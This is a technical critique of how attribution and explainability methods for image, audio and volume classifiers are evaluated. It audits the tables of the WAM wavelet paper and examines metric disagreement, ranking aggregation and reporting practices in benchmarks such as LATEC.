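WAM-IGᵢ(z) = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(W⁻¹(z′ + t(z − z′)))/∂zᵢ dt

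If all reference coefficients are zero, they describe an input of zeros. The WAM-IG scores then sum to f(x) − f(0), as in ordinary integrated gradients, but each score belongs to a wavelet coefficient instead of a pixel. The paper restricts this completeness property to smooth wavelets and excludes Haar. The restriction is unnecessary because the inverse wavelet transform W⁻¹ is linear, and therefore differentiable, for any wavelet.

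The argument for the method is that a pixel map shows only where the evidence is, while a coefficient map also shows its scale. Kasmi and colleagues added up the scores at each scale over 1,000 photographs and found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary ResNet did, which agrees with earlier research. This comparison is fairly convincing because all the networks received the same photographs.

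### The main table

The main comparison uses 400 recordings from ESC-50, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the 298 test scans of AdrenalMNIST3D, with one network for each dataset. The score, called faithfulness in the paper, is insertion minus deletion, and the stated replacement value is zero. An earlier version, *One Wave to Explain Them All* (2024), left volumes out of the scoring for lack of comparable methods. The published version adds them by running WAM inside the LATEC framework. It is also presented as the first evaluation of an attribution method on several types of data, but Klein and colleagues had already used LATEC on images, volumes and point clouds, so the new part is the audio.

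These are the scores as printed, with EfficientNet as the network for images and 3D Former for volumes:

| Data | Score | WAM-IG | WAM-SG | Saliency | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Insertion | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.220 | 0.274 | 0.251 | 0.267 |
| Audio | Deletion | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.154 | 0.201 | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Audio | Difference | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.184 | 0.264 |
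| Images | Insertion | 0.447 | 0.419 | 0.148 | 0.364 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Images | Deletion | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.140 | 0.303 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Images | Difference | 0.370 | 0.350 | 0.008 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Volumes | Insertion | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.689 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Volumes | Deletion | 0.621 | 0.648 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Volumes | Difference | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.009 | −0.055 | −0.051 | −0.077 |

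According to the paper, WAM outperforms all other methods on images and volumes in both tests. The paper also claims that, on audio, WAM has the best insertion score and does as well as the other methods on deletion and on the difference. The deletion claim is wrong, because WAM's two variants have the worst deletion scores of the six methods.

### Checking the numbers

Subtracting deletion from insertion and comparing the results with the appendix reveals six discrepancies:

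| Entry in the main table | Printed | Recomputed or in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, integrated gradients, difference | 0.264 | 0.220 |
| Images, WAM-IG, insertion | 0.447 | 0.419 |
| Images, WAM-SG, insertion | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Volumes, saliency, insertion | 0.751 | 0.715 |
| Volumes, Grad-CAM, insertion | 0.689 | 0.679 |
| Volumes, WAM-IG, deletion | 0.621 | 0.613 |

None of these errors changes how the methods rank by difference. Integrated gradients remains first on audio even with a difference of 0.220. A similar error affects the same method on recordings with added noise, where the paper prints 0.310 but 0.312 − 0.045 is 0.267. On images, the main table almost certainly swaps the insertion scores of the two WAM variants. The printed differences match only the appendix values (0.419 − 0.049 = 0.370 and 0.447 − 0.097 = 0.350), and the 2024 version has the same values as the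 appendix.

The saliency entry matters more because, with either possible value, WAM has a clear lead only on deletion. Someone may have transposed the digits of 0.715 and 0.751, and the difference is 0.009 with one value and −0.027 with the other. With 0.751, saliency has the best insertion score on volumes, which contradicts the claim that WAM wins both tests. With 0.715, WAM-IG wins on insertion by 0.004, which is too little to mean much on 298 scans.

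One table in the appendix swaps the names of the two WAM variants and lists an impossible correlation of 1.151. Another compares three wavelets and lists insertion and deletion scores that are identical across all three to eight decimal places, for both images and volumes. Kasmi and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of wavelet doesn't affect the explanations, but it seems more likely that the software used the same wavelet each time. Different wavelets produce different coefficients, so removing the top 10% should leave at least slightly different images.

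### Results for other networks

Kasmi and colleagues describe their choice of network for each data type as arbitrary, and the appendix shows how much that choice affects the results. The table gives insertion minus deletion for the better WAM variant and the best other method, with the settings from the main table in bold. SONYC-UST is a set of city recordings.

| Data | Network | WAM | Best other method |
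|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 0.438 | 0.184 (Grad-CAM++) |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 0.359 | 0.072 (Grad-CAM) |
| **ImageNet** | **EfficientNet** | 0.370 | 0.061 (Grad-CAM) |
| ImageNet | DeiT (transformer) | 0.423 | 0.162 (Grad-CAM) |
| AdrenalMNIST3D | ResNet3D | −0.224 | 0.115 (SmoothGrad) |
| AdrenalMNIST3D | EfficientNet3D | 0.086 | 0.003 (guided backpropagation) |
| **AdrenalMNIST3D** | **3D Former** | 0.106 | −0.004 (guided backpropagation) |
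| VesselMNIST3D | ResNet3D | −0.054 | 0.137 (SmoothGrad) |
| VesselMNIST3D | EfficientNet3D | −0.630 | −0.674 (SmoothGrad) |
| VesselMNIST3D | 3D Former | 0.020 | 0.045 (SmoothGrad) |
| MNIST3D (digits) | ResNet3D | −0.094 | −0.110 (guided backpropagation) |
| **ESC-50** | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.220 (integrated gradients) |
| SONYC-UST | Convolutional | −0.075 | 0.151 (integrated gradients) |

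For each data type, the main table shows the setting most favourable to WAM. This doesn't affect which method wins on photographs, where WAM leads by a wide margin with all four networks, but it does on volumes, where WAM wins four of the seven settings and SmoothGrad wins the other three. With ResNet3D on AdrenalMNIST3D, every version of WAM scores below every rival. SmoothGrad's wins are a little surprising, because Klein and colleagues found that it did not substantially improve faithfulness in the same framework.

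WAM-SG did better than WAM-IG on ESC-50 and with two of the four image networks. The explanation that WAM-IG beats WAM-SG because integration captures how the scales relate to each other therefore also needs qualifying.

### Removing coefficients and removing pixels

The appendix defines the two tests for wavelet coefficients, so they set coefficients, not pixels, to zero in the order given by the WAM map. It doesn't specify what the tests remove for the other methods. Those methods' maps have one score per pixel, or per bin of the mel spectrogram for audio, so the tests almost certainly removed pixels or bins. This can't be confirmed from the code because, as of April 2026, Gabriel Kasmi's repository contained the method and an example but no evaluation scripts, with the replication code promised for later.

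Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a value of 4, and the network outputs a quarter of their average, which is 1. The image has no detail, so a two-level Haar transform gives one coefficient that holds the average and three that are zero.

| What the test removes or restores | Deletion outputs | Deletion score | Insertion outputs | Insertion score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, any order | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
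| Coefficients, WAM-IG order | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Coefficients, random order (average) | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary integrated gradients assigns 0.25 to each pixel, and WAM-IG assigns 1 to the average coefficient. Both maps describe the network correctly, but one scores 0.75 and the other 0. No pixel map could score better, because the evidence is spread evenly over the pixels.

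Photographs are less extreme, but a few coarse coefficients describe much of what they show. With a mask optimised for the purpose, Kasmi and colleagues could zero up to 90% of an image's coefficients without lowering the class score. An insertion test that restores large coefficients first would therefore produce a blurry but recognisable picture early on, while one that restores scattered pixels would not. This probably explains part of WAM's lead on photographs.

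WAM-IG also multiplies by the coefficient, so it favours large coefficients whatever the network has learned. That may be why its maps changed less than WAM-SG's in the randomisation check. The paper instead attributes the difference to a bias towards low frequencies that even random networks have, though both effects could contribute.

The audio results include a comparison of the methods on the same kind of element. When Kasmi and colleagues computed WAM maps for mel spectrogram bins on ESC-50, the difference fell from 0.197 to 0.009 for WAM-SG and from 0.176 to 0.000 for WAM-IG, below all four rivals. The choice of element may explain much of this drop, but an implementation difference may also contribute, because a WAM-SG map of mel bins should closely resemble an ordinary SmoothGrad map, which scored 0.184. On SONYC-UST, the mel versions did slightly better than the wavelet versions.

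It is less clear whether the test removed voxels or coefficients from volumes. LATEC's tests work on voxels, so WAM may have been compared with the other methods on equal terms there, which would fit its less consistent results. However, the appendix defines the coefficient version of the test for all data types.

### Rows that need an explanation

On MNIST3D, all ten maps have insertion scores between 0.104 and 0.108. Chance is 0.1 for ten digits, so the network's output apparently stayed at chance until the volume was nearly complete. The insertion test therefore can't distinguish between the methods, and ranking them by insertion minus deletion gives the same order as ranking them by deletion alone. WAM-IG's first place here depends only on the deletion test, where it scores 0.200 against 0.218 for guided backpropagation.

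**VesselMNIST3D with EfficientNet3D.** Every difference lies between −0.630 and −0.747. If both tests used the same replacement, a random ordering would average zero, and all ten maps would be far worse than random. It seems unlikely that such different formulas would all rank the voxels almost backwards. More likely, the tests used different replacements. LATEC's insertion test starts from noise, while the paper's appendix specifies zeros. If this network assigns noise to the wrong class and an empty volume to the right one, insertion scores will be low and deletion scores high for any map. The network is probably not the problem, since the one Klein and colleagues trained with this architecture classified 91.6% of the test scans correctly.

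The same mismatch could explain the negative scores on AdrenalMNIST3D, so a negative score in these tables doesn't show that a map is worse than random.

On the audio dataset ESC-50, the wavelet maps have the best scores for insertion and input fidelity but the worst for deletion and faithfulness on spectra. The first two scores measure how well the network's prediction holds up when only the sound marked as important is kept, and the other two measure how much the prediction suffers when that sound is removed. They can disagree when parts of the input are redundant. If a network outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ and both are 1, restoring either one alone recovers the full output, and removing either one alone changes nothing. The insertion and deletion scores are then both 0.75 in any order, which looks very good for insertion and very bad for deletion.

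The ESC-50 scores fit this explanation. In an additive model, random orderings score halfway between a map's insertion and deletion scores. On ESC-50, that halfway point is about 0.16 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad but 0.35 for both wavelet variants. Real networks aren't additive, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even randomly ordered wavelet coefficients might get a better insertion score than any of the competing methods.

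On SONYC-UST, by contrast, the wavelet maps have the lowest insertion scores and the highest faithfulness on spectra. Input fidelity is the only metric on which they do best on both data sets, and a mask that keeps the whole recording would get a perfect score on it. An earlier version of *One Wave to Explain Them All* listed faithfulness on spectra as a win for WAM on ESC-50, although both wavelet variants had the lowest scores for it in the paper's table. The claim is not in the published version.

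### What a random ordering would settle

The paper has no results for random orderings. Adding them for each network and each type of element would answer several of these questions. If a random ordering scored about −0.7 on VesselMNIST3D with EfficientNet3D, the replacement values would explain the negative scores, and WAM-IG's −0.630 would be a modest improvement on random. If it scored 0, all ten maps would be worse than random.

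On photographs, integrated gradients averages 0.001 over the four networks, SmoothGrad 0.009 and guided backpropagation 0.000. A random ordering should also score 0 if both tests used zeros for missing pixels. These three methods' orderings may contain no useful information, or they may beat random on deletion and lose by the same amount on insertion, as Englebert and colleagues' results for sharp maps would suggest. Separate random scores for deletion and insertion would show which explanation is right.

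Random orderings would not make the comparison between coefficients and pixels fair. In the four-pixel example, a random ordering scores 0 for both, but the best possible score is 0.75 for coefficients and 0 for pixels. Two further controls would help. The first ranks coefficients by size alone, without using the network, much as Becker and colleagues ranked audio samples by loudness. If WAM barely beat this ordering, its scores would mostly reflect how well wavelets summarise a picture. The second spreads each coefficient's score over the pixels it covers and then removes pixels for every method.

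### Which claims survive

The claim for photographs is the strongest. WAM had the largest difference between insertion and deletion with all four networks, though much of its lead may come from the choice of elements. It also won a pointing game on 1,456 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard set with boxes drawn around the objects. Depending on the network, WAM-IG hit the right object in 59 to 63% of cases and Grad-CAM in 44 to 53%. This test removes nothing, so it avoids the problem of coefficients and pixels. But it measures agreement with marked regions rather than faithfulness, and the paper doesn't report how often pointing at the centre would succeed. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also scored identically for all four networks, which suggests another error.

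On μ-fidelity, by contrast, integrated gradients had the highest average score (0.228). WAM-SG averaged 0.213 and WAM-IG 0.171, the second lowest of the eight methods. The paper describes WAM as in line with existing approaches on this metric, which is a generous description of WAM-IG's result.

For volumes, WAM does better with some combinations of network and data, but the evidence doesn't show a general advantage. For audio, WAM has a much better insertion score on ESC-50, but integrated gradients has the larger difference on both data sets. The claim that WAM matches or outperforms existing methods on all three types of data is therefore too strong. The results also depend on using zero as the replacement value, a problem that Picard and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the WAM paper, later studied.

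WAM's main practical advantage is that its maps separate coarse structure from fine detail. The audit doesn't affect this advantage, which follows from the transform and may be reason enough to use WAM.

### Why scores can't be compared across data types

A reader of the main table might conclude that WAM-IG works best on images (0.370), less well on audio (0.176) and worst on volumes (0.098). The scores don't support this, because their possible range depends on the task. Suppose an emptied input gives every class the same probability. The output then falls to 0.001 on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, to 0.02 on ESC-50 with 50, and only to 0.5 on AdrenalMNIST3D with two. If the intact input has an output of 1, we can rescale a deletion score D with the chance level c:

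(D − c) / (1 − c)

WAM-IG's printed deletion scores are 0.260 on audio and 0.621 on volumes, but both become 0.24. The score for images stays at about 0.05.

Even this correction is too simple, because an emptied input doesn't always produce chance-level outputs. On VesselMNIST3D with EfficientNet3D, the deletion scores of 0.76 to 0.88 suggest that the output stayed far above 0.5 for most of the test. Evaluators would need to measure both the random score and the output for a fully replaced input in each setting. Even then, the number of elements, their redundancy and the meaning of zero would differ between a photograph, a recording and a scan. Klein and colleagues conclude that raw scores "have no semantic meaning" and compare the methods' ranks instead.

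## Turning several metrics into a ranking

Comparing ranks instead of raw scores removes the problem of units, but an evaluator still has to decide which metric to rank by. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods. On images, eight of them came first on at least one of the 11 faithfulness metrics. One of the eight, LRP, ranked between 11th and 16th on the other ten metrics. A paper that reports only one metric could therefore present any of these eight methods as the best. Combining several metrics makes the ranking depend less on the choice of any one metric, but some ways of combining them make the ranking worse.

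### How an average can mislead

Averaging raw scores gives the most weight to the metric with the widest range. Suppose method A scores 0.50 and 0.30 on two metrics that run from 0 to 1, and 2 on a metric with no upper limit, while method B scores 0.45, 0.28 and 5. B has the higher average (1.91 against 0.93), although A scores higher on two of the three metrics. Rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1 helps, but a single extreme score can then leave the other scores on that metric close together.

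Averaging ranks avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which other methods are in the comparison:

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B comes first here. Without C and D, A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A comes first, although neither method has changed. Researchers who choose the competitors for their own method can change the winner this way without noticing.

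Averaging metrics that measure nearly the same property also counts that property twice. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for such duplicates among 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two metrics rank all methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Two measures of how concentrated a map is had a τ between 0.94 and 1.00 in three settings. The average and the maximum change of a map under slight noise had a τ between 0.88 and 1.00. No two faithfulness metrics were this similar in all three settings.

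### Testing whether metrics agree

LATEC covers 20 metrics, nine data sets and three networks per data set. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (how stable a map is when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (how concentrated the map is). Some attribution methods don't work with every network or type of data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, data set and network. Klein and colleagues computed 50 scores for each.

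To test whether the faithfulness metrics agree, the researchers collected the ranks that the metrics gave one method on one data set and network. If the metrics agree, these ranks lie close together. Random ranks from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of 4.9. The researchers used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two distributions, to check whether the actual ranks vary significantly less than random ones at a significance level of 10%. They repeated the test for every data set and network.

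The table shows the share of tests on images that found agreement about faithfulness. The other columns give the mean rank over all 11 metrics and the ranks on four of them.

| Method | Tests finding agreement | Mean rank | Deletion | Insertion | Segment removal | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.67 | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Expected gradients | 1.00 | 5.9 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 7.1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
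| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 7.5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 8.0 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 0.00 | 9.3 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Gradient | 0.67 | 10.7 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| LRP | 0.22 | 12.5 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 14.3 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 11 |

The average over all 17 methods is 0.39, so the metrics agreed in fewer than half of the tests. Even this may overstate the agreement, because at a 10% level a method with random ranks would still pass about one test in ten. If the nine tests for each method were independent, such a method would pass two or more 23% of the time, so the 0.22 for gradient × input and LRP is compatible with no agreement. Expected gradients passed all nine tests, yet its ranks on the individual metrics range from 1st to 11th. Agreement also doesn't mean that a method is good, since the metrics consistently rank KernelSHAP low.

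Much of the disagreement between metrics seems to come from the size of the pieces they remove. When the test deletes single pixels, the four best methods are integrated gradients, DeepLift, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which all produce detailed maps. When it removes whole segments, the three best are Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, which all produce coarse ones. Occlusion, which makes its maps by covering patches, ranks 3rd in a test that removes patches but 16th in pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the method and the test.

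### Aggregate, then rank

Klein and colleagues propose the following scheme:

1. For each method, metric, data set and network, take the median of the rescaled scores.
2. Average these medians over the data sets and networks for one type of data.
3. Rank the methods on each metric separately.
4. Report each method's mean rank, median rank and standard deviation over the metrics, next to the individual ranks.

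The last step is the most useful because it shows whether a middling average comes from consistently middling ranks or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones. The paper describes the first step inconsistently. Its flow chart describes rescaling the 50 scores of each combination to run from 0 to 1, which would mean rescaling each method separately. If one method scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, both would then have a median of 0.5. Elsewhere the paper describes rescaling by metric and data set, which preserves the difference between the methods and is presumably what the researchers did.

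Their main finding is that expected gradients consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. They recommend trying it first, especially when it is hard to choose a reference input. Its mean ranks support this less evenly than the summary suggests:

| Data | Methods ranked | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 5.9 (2nd) | 4.2 (1st) |
| Volumes | 17 | 7.0 (4th) | 5.3 (2nd) |
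| Point clouds | 14 | 8.0 (joint 8th) | 7.5 (8th) |

The result is strong for images and fairly strong for volumes. On point clouds, expected gradients does no better than chance, since random ranks would average 7.5. Its lead in robustness on images is partly due to double counting, because three of the six robustness metrics are versions of relative stability. It ranks first on all three, but 9th, 7th and 6th on the others. If we count the three versions as one metric, it still comes first, with a mean rank of 5.8 against 6.3 for guided backpropagation.

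Expected gradients, also called GradientSHAP, scored best on one of the removal tests in the deepfake study by Grinberg and colleagues but was the worst at locating fake speech. LATEC has no localisation scores, so its ranking can't show this kind of conflict.

### When agreement comes from a shared flaw

In LATEC, the three complexity metrics agree most strongly, and every method passed every test on images. Expected gradients ranks last on all three. However, Klein and colleagues trust these metrics least. The metrics agree because they share a definition of complexity, which may be wrong. They treat pixels independently and ignore where they are, so a compact Grad-CAM blob counts as more complex than a few scattered dots.

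The same objection applies to faithfulness. Ten of the 11 metrics measure how the network responds to altered inputs, so if it handles unfamiliar images badly, all ten may be affected. The exception, sufficiency, checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same prediction, and it is the metric that ranks LRP first. But sufficiency hardly works on ImageNet, because 50 photographs drawn at random from 1,000 classes should include only about one pair with the same class. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that the other ten metrics share a bias against LRP.

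Klein and colleagues also adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely distinguished the methods. They finished these adjustments before looking at any rankings, which is a good safeguard against favouring a particular method. However, clearer differences between the scores don't necessarily mean that the resulting ranking is correct.

Agreement between metrics that work differently is still some evidence for a ranking, because unrelated errors are unlikely to produce the same ranking. On images, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion ranked methods similarly, while ROAD tended to rank them in the opposite order. A method that does fairly well on both ROAD and the other three metrics, as expected gradients does, deserves more confidence than one whose good average comes from ROAD alone or from the other three alone.

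Another way to evaluate a metric is to test it on maps known to be bad. Stassin and colleagues included a random map, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three poorly. Pixel flipping and a version of it that removes patches even gave the random map a good rank with a ResNet-50. A good rank is most worrying for the random map. It is less clearly an error for the blob, because photographs usually show the object in the centre and the network may well rely on that area.

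Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus to produce the reliability scores they reported for their revised randomisation checks. It tests a metric with slight and severe disturbances, so it doesn't need bad maps. It can show that a metric is noisy, but it can't establish that the metric measures faithfulness. A metric that only measured how speckled a map is might pass, because slight noise would hardly affect the speckle, while randomised weights would change it.

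### Rankings for a single image

An average over thousands of images can be precise and still be a poor guide to the next image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with Krippendorff's α, the statistic that Fresz and colleagues later used for grids of photographs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the rankings from different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. With many images, α is roughly the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. Tomsett and colleagues ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The highest α was 0.48, for replacing the 100 most relevant pixels with the average colour. Leaving out the edge detector, which was easy to rank, lowered α to 0.37, and also using random colours instead of the average lowered it to 0.13.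 Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

A low α can come from measurement noise or from real differences between images, and α doesn't distinguish the two. Both papers argue that a metric has to be reliable to be valid, which is true of noise. But if coarse maps really are better for large objects and detailed maps for small ones, a perfect metric would also rank the methods differently from image to image. A low α does show that the best method on average may be a bad choice for the scan a doctor is looking at.

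*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent. But the results then apply to networks trained that way, which may not be the ones people want to explain.

Tomsett and colleagues also found that changing the order of removal reversed the average ranking. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient × input ranked first if they removed the most relevant pixels first, and last if they removed the least relevant first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test. This seems to be partly because the tests measured the network's output as a probability. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the predicted class could hardly raise its probability, and correct negative scores did little to improve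 a method's result. On the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, the methods that assign negative scores did better than random.

### Opposite results from deletion and insertion

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, ran deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are the ranks for an ordinary ResNet-18:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average |
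|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.83, and for the study's other two networks it is −0.89 and −0.71. The two rankings are clear and nearly opposite, but averaging them in the last column makes the methods look close. Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, so we can infer little about the usual version from its extreme ranks. Without Grad-CAM, the correlations are still −0.70, −0.90 and −0.50.

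They conclude that neither test may be reliable and propose a third, which removes nothing. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map a to the image x and measures how far accuracy falls:

xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + εa

The gradient and SmoothGrad did best, and the paper recommends the gradient as the main attribution method. But the new test is biased towards the gradient, because in a linear model no map of the same overall length changes the output more. If we scale the maps for the four-feature model from the first section to a length of 1, adding the gradient changes the output by 1.01 and adding gradient × input changes it by 0.62. The test measures sensitivity, so it can't show which method best describes contributions.

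### Results that don't carry over

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, tested methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight data sets. For example, they compared DeepLift with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of the images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLift did better on most images for almost all metrics, so choosing between the two by their MNIST results would have led to the wrong choice for ImageNet.

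Results differed even between MNIST and Fashion MNIST, although their images are the same size and the researchers used the same network architecture for both. On MNIST, most methods beat a random map on nearly all metrics, but on Fashion MNIST, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family did much worse than the other methods. XRAI passed the randomisation check on MNIST but failed it on other data sets.

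Klein and colleagues, by contrast, report that rankings typically generalise well across data sets. Averaging probably explains part of the disagreement, since the mean of 11 conflicting ranks tends towards the middle on every data set. Their results also contain clear exceptions, such as Occlusion, whose mean faithfulness rank was 9 on the adrenal glands, 5 on the organs and 13 on the vessels.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use one replacement value or several. Gevaert and colleagues found that deletion scores on ImageNet with three different replacements correlated at 0.75 to 0.87, and they recommend choosing the most sensible replacement instead of testing many. Stassin and colleagues found correlations below 0.2 between some replacements for pixel flipping, and they recommend using several. Gevaert and colleagues compared a single method's scores across images, while Stassin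 and colleagues compared the average scores of different methods. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images with zeros and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with blur, and method B has 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65 with both. Each method's scores correlate perfectly across images, but A has the better (lower) average with zeros and B has the better average with blur. The comparison by Stassin and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for ranking methods.

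### Settings and selective reporting

Most attribution methods have settings that can matter as much as the choice of method. In CLEVR-XAI, changing the reference input raised integrated gradients' score from 0.27 to 0.71. Klein and colleagues tested three realistic combinations of settings for expected gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLift on ImageNet, and most of the differences were not significant. This is reassuring, but they tested only three combinations, and 50 images may be too few to detect moderate differences. The amount of noise added in expected gradients did significantly affect its robustness and complexity scores. Klein and colleagues had chosen their original settings by looking at the maps, so judgements of plausibility may have influenced their comparison of faithfulness.

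This freedom makes it easy to favour one's own method, even unintentionally. Wickstrøm and colleagues varied only the details of one metric, and by searching through 18 common test settings they could make any of three methods win on chest X-rays. Choosing between metrics gives even more freedom. Grad-CAM doesn't come first on any of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics for images. But if a paper reported only segment removal, ROAD and monotonicity correlation, Grad-CAM would rank 3rd, 4th and 4th. Its mean rank of 3.7 would be the best of all 17 methods, ahead of DeepSHAP at 4.7. Each of these metrics is a respectable choice, and readers couldn't tell from the paper that eight others existed.

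### Do high scores predict usefulness?

People usually want an attribution map for a task, such as catching a network's mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether maps helped 320 lay people and 11 experts judge if a network had labelled images correctly. The maps helped no more than showing the most similar training images did. When the images had to be sorted by dog breed, people with maps did worse than the network alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well people and the network did together.

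This is good evidence against choosing a method for such a task by its scores. It is weaker evidence that the scores fail to measure faithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful map may not help anyone spot an error. If a network mistakes one terrier for another because of its ears, a faithful map marks the ears, just as it would if the network had named the breed correctly.

Usefulness also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked people to learn how a classifier behaves and then predict its decisions in three situations: finding a bias, understanding a strategy for a task that is hard for non-experts, and understanding failures. The usefulness of each attribution method varied widely across these situations. A single overall score cannot predict this variation because it is the same for every task.

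User preference is a separate criterion. Listeners in the study by Paissan and colleagues preferred audio explanations that preserved less of the network's decision. Gevaert and colleagues warn that user studies are hard to set up and may not transfer to other data sets. The warning is fair, but it also applies to their own metrics.

### What to report

Gevaert and colleagues suggest a workflow that begins with a simple control and a choice of metrics, discards methods that fail the randomisation check, and ends with direct comparisons between the best candidates. Given the doubts about that check, a failure is better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for exclusion. A comparison that others can interpret should also meet these conditions:

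1. The researchers choose the metrics before seeing any results, include metrics that work in different ways, and publish every one they compute. Near-duplicates count as one metric.
2. Every table has a row for random orderings, measured separately for each network, data set and replacement value. An edge detector, or a ranking by brightness or loudness, shows how much a method gains from the input alone.
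3. Scores for several replacement values appear side by side, without averaging, and at least one replacement differs from every reference input in the comparison.
4. Differences between methods come with confidence intervals, computed image by image. If a difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, the 95% interval is about ±0.055 with 50 images, ±0.025 with 256 and ±0.009 with 2,000. The share of images on which one method beats the other is also worth giving. With 17 methods there are 136 pairs, so about seven would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance alone unless the researchers correct for this.
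5. Each method's layer, reference input, noise level and number of samples are fixed in advance, using images that are not in the test. Competing methods get as much tuning as the new one.
6. Results appear for each data set and network before any average over them.
7. A combined ranking includes the rank on each metric and the standard deviation of those ranks, along with the list of methods ranked.
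8. Any claim that a map helps people rests on a test with people doing that task, with a control group that sees the network's prediction but no map.
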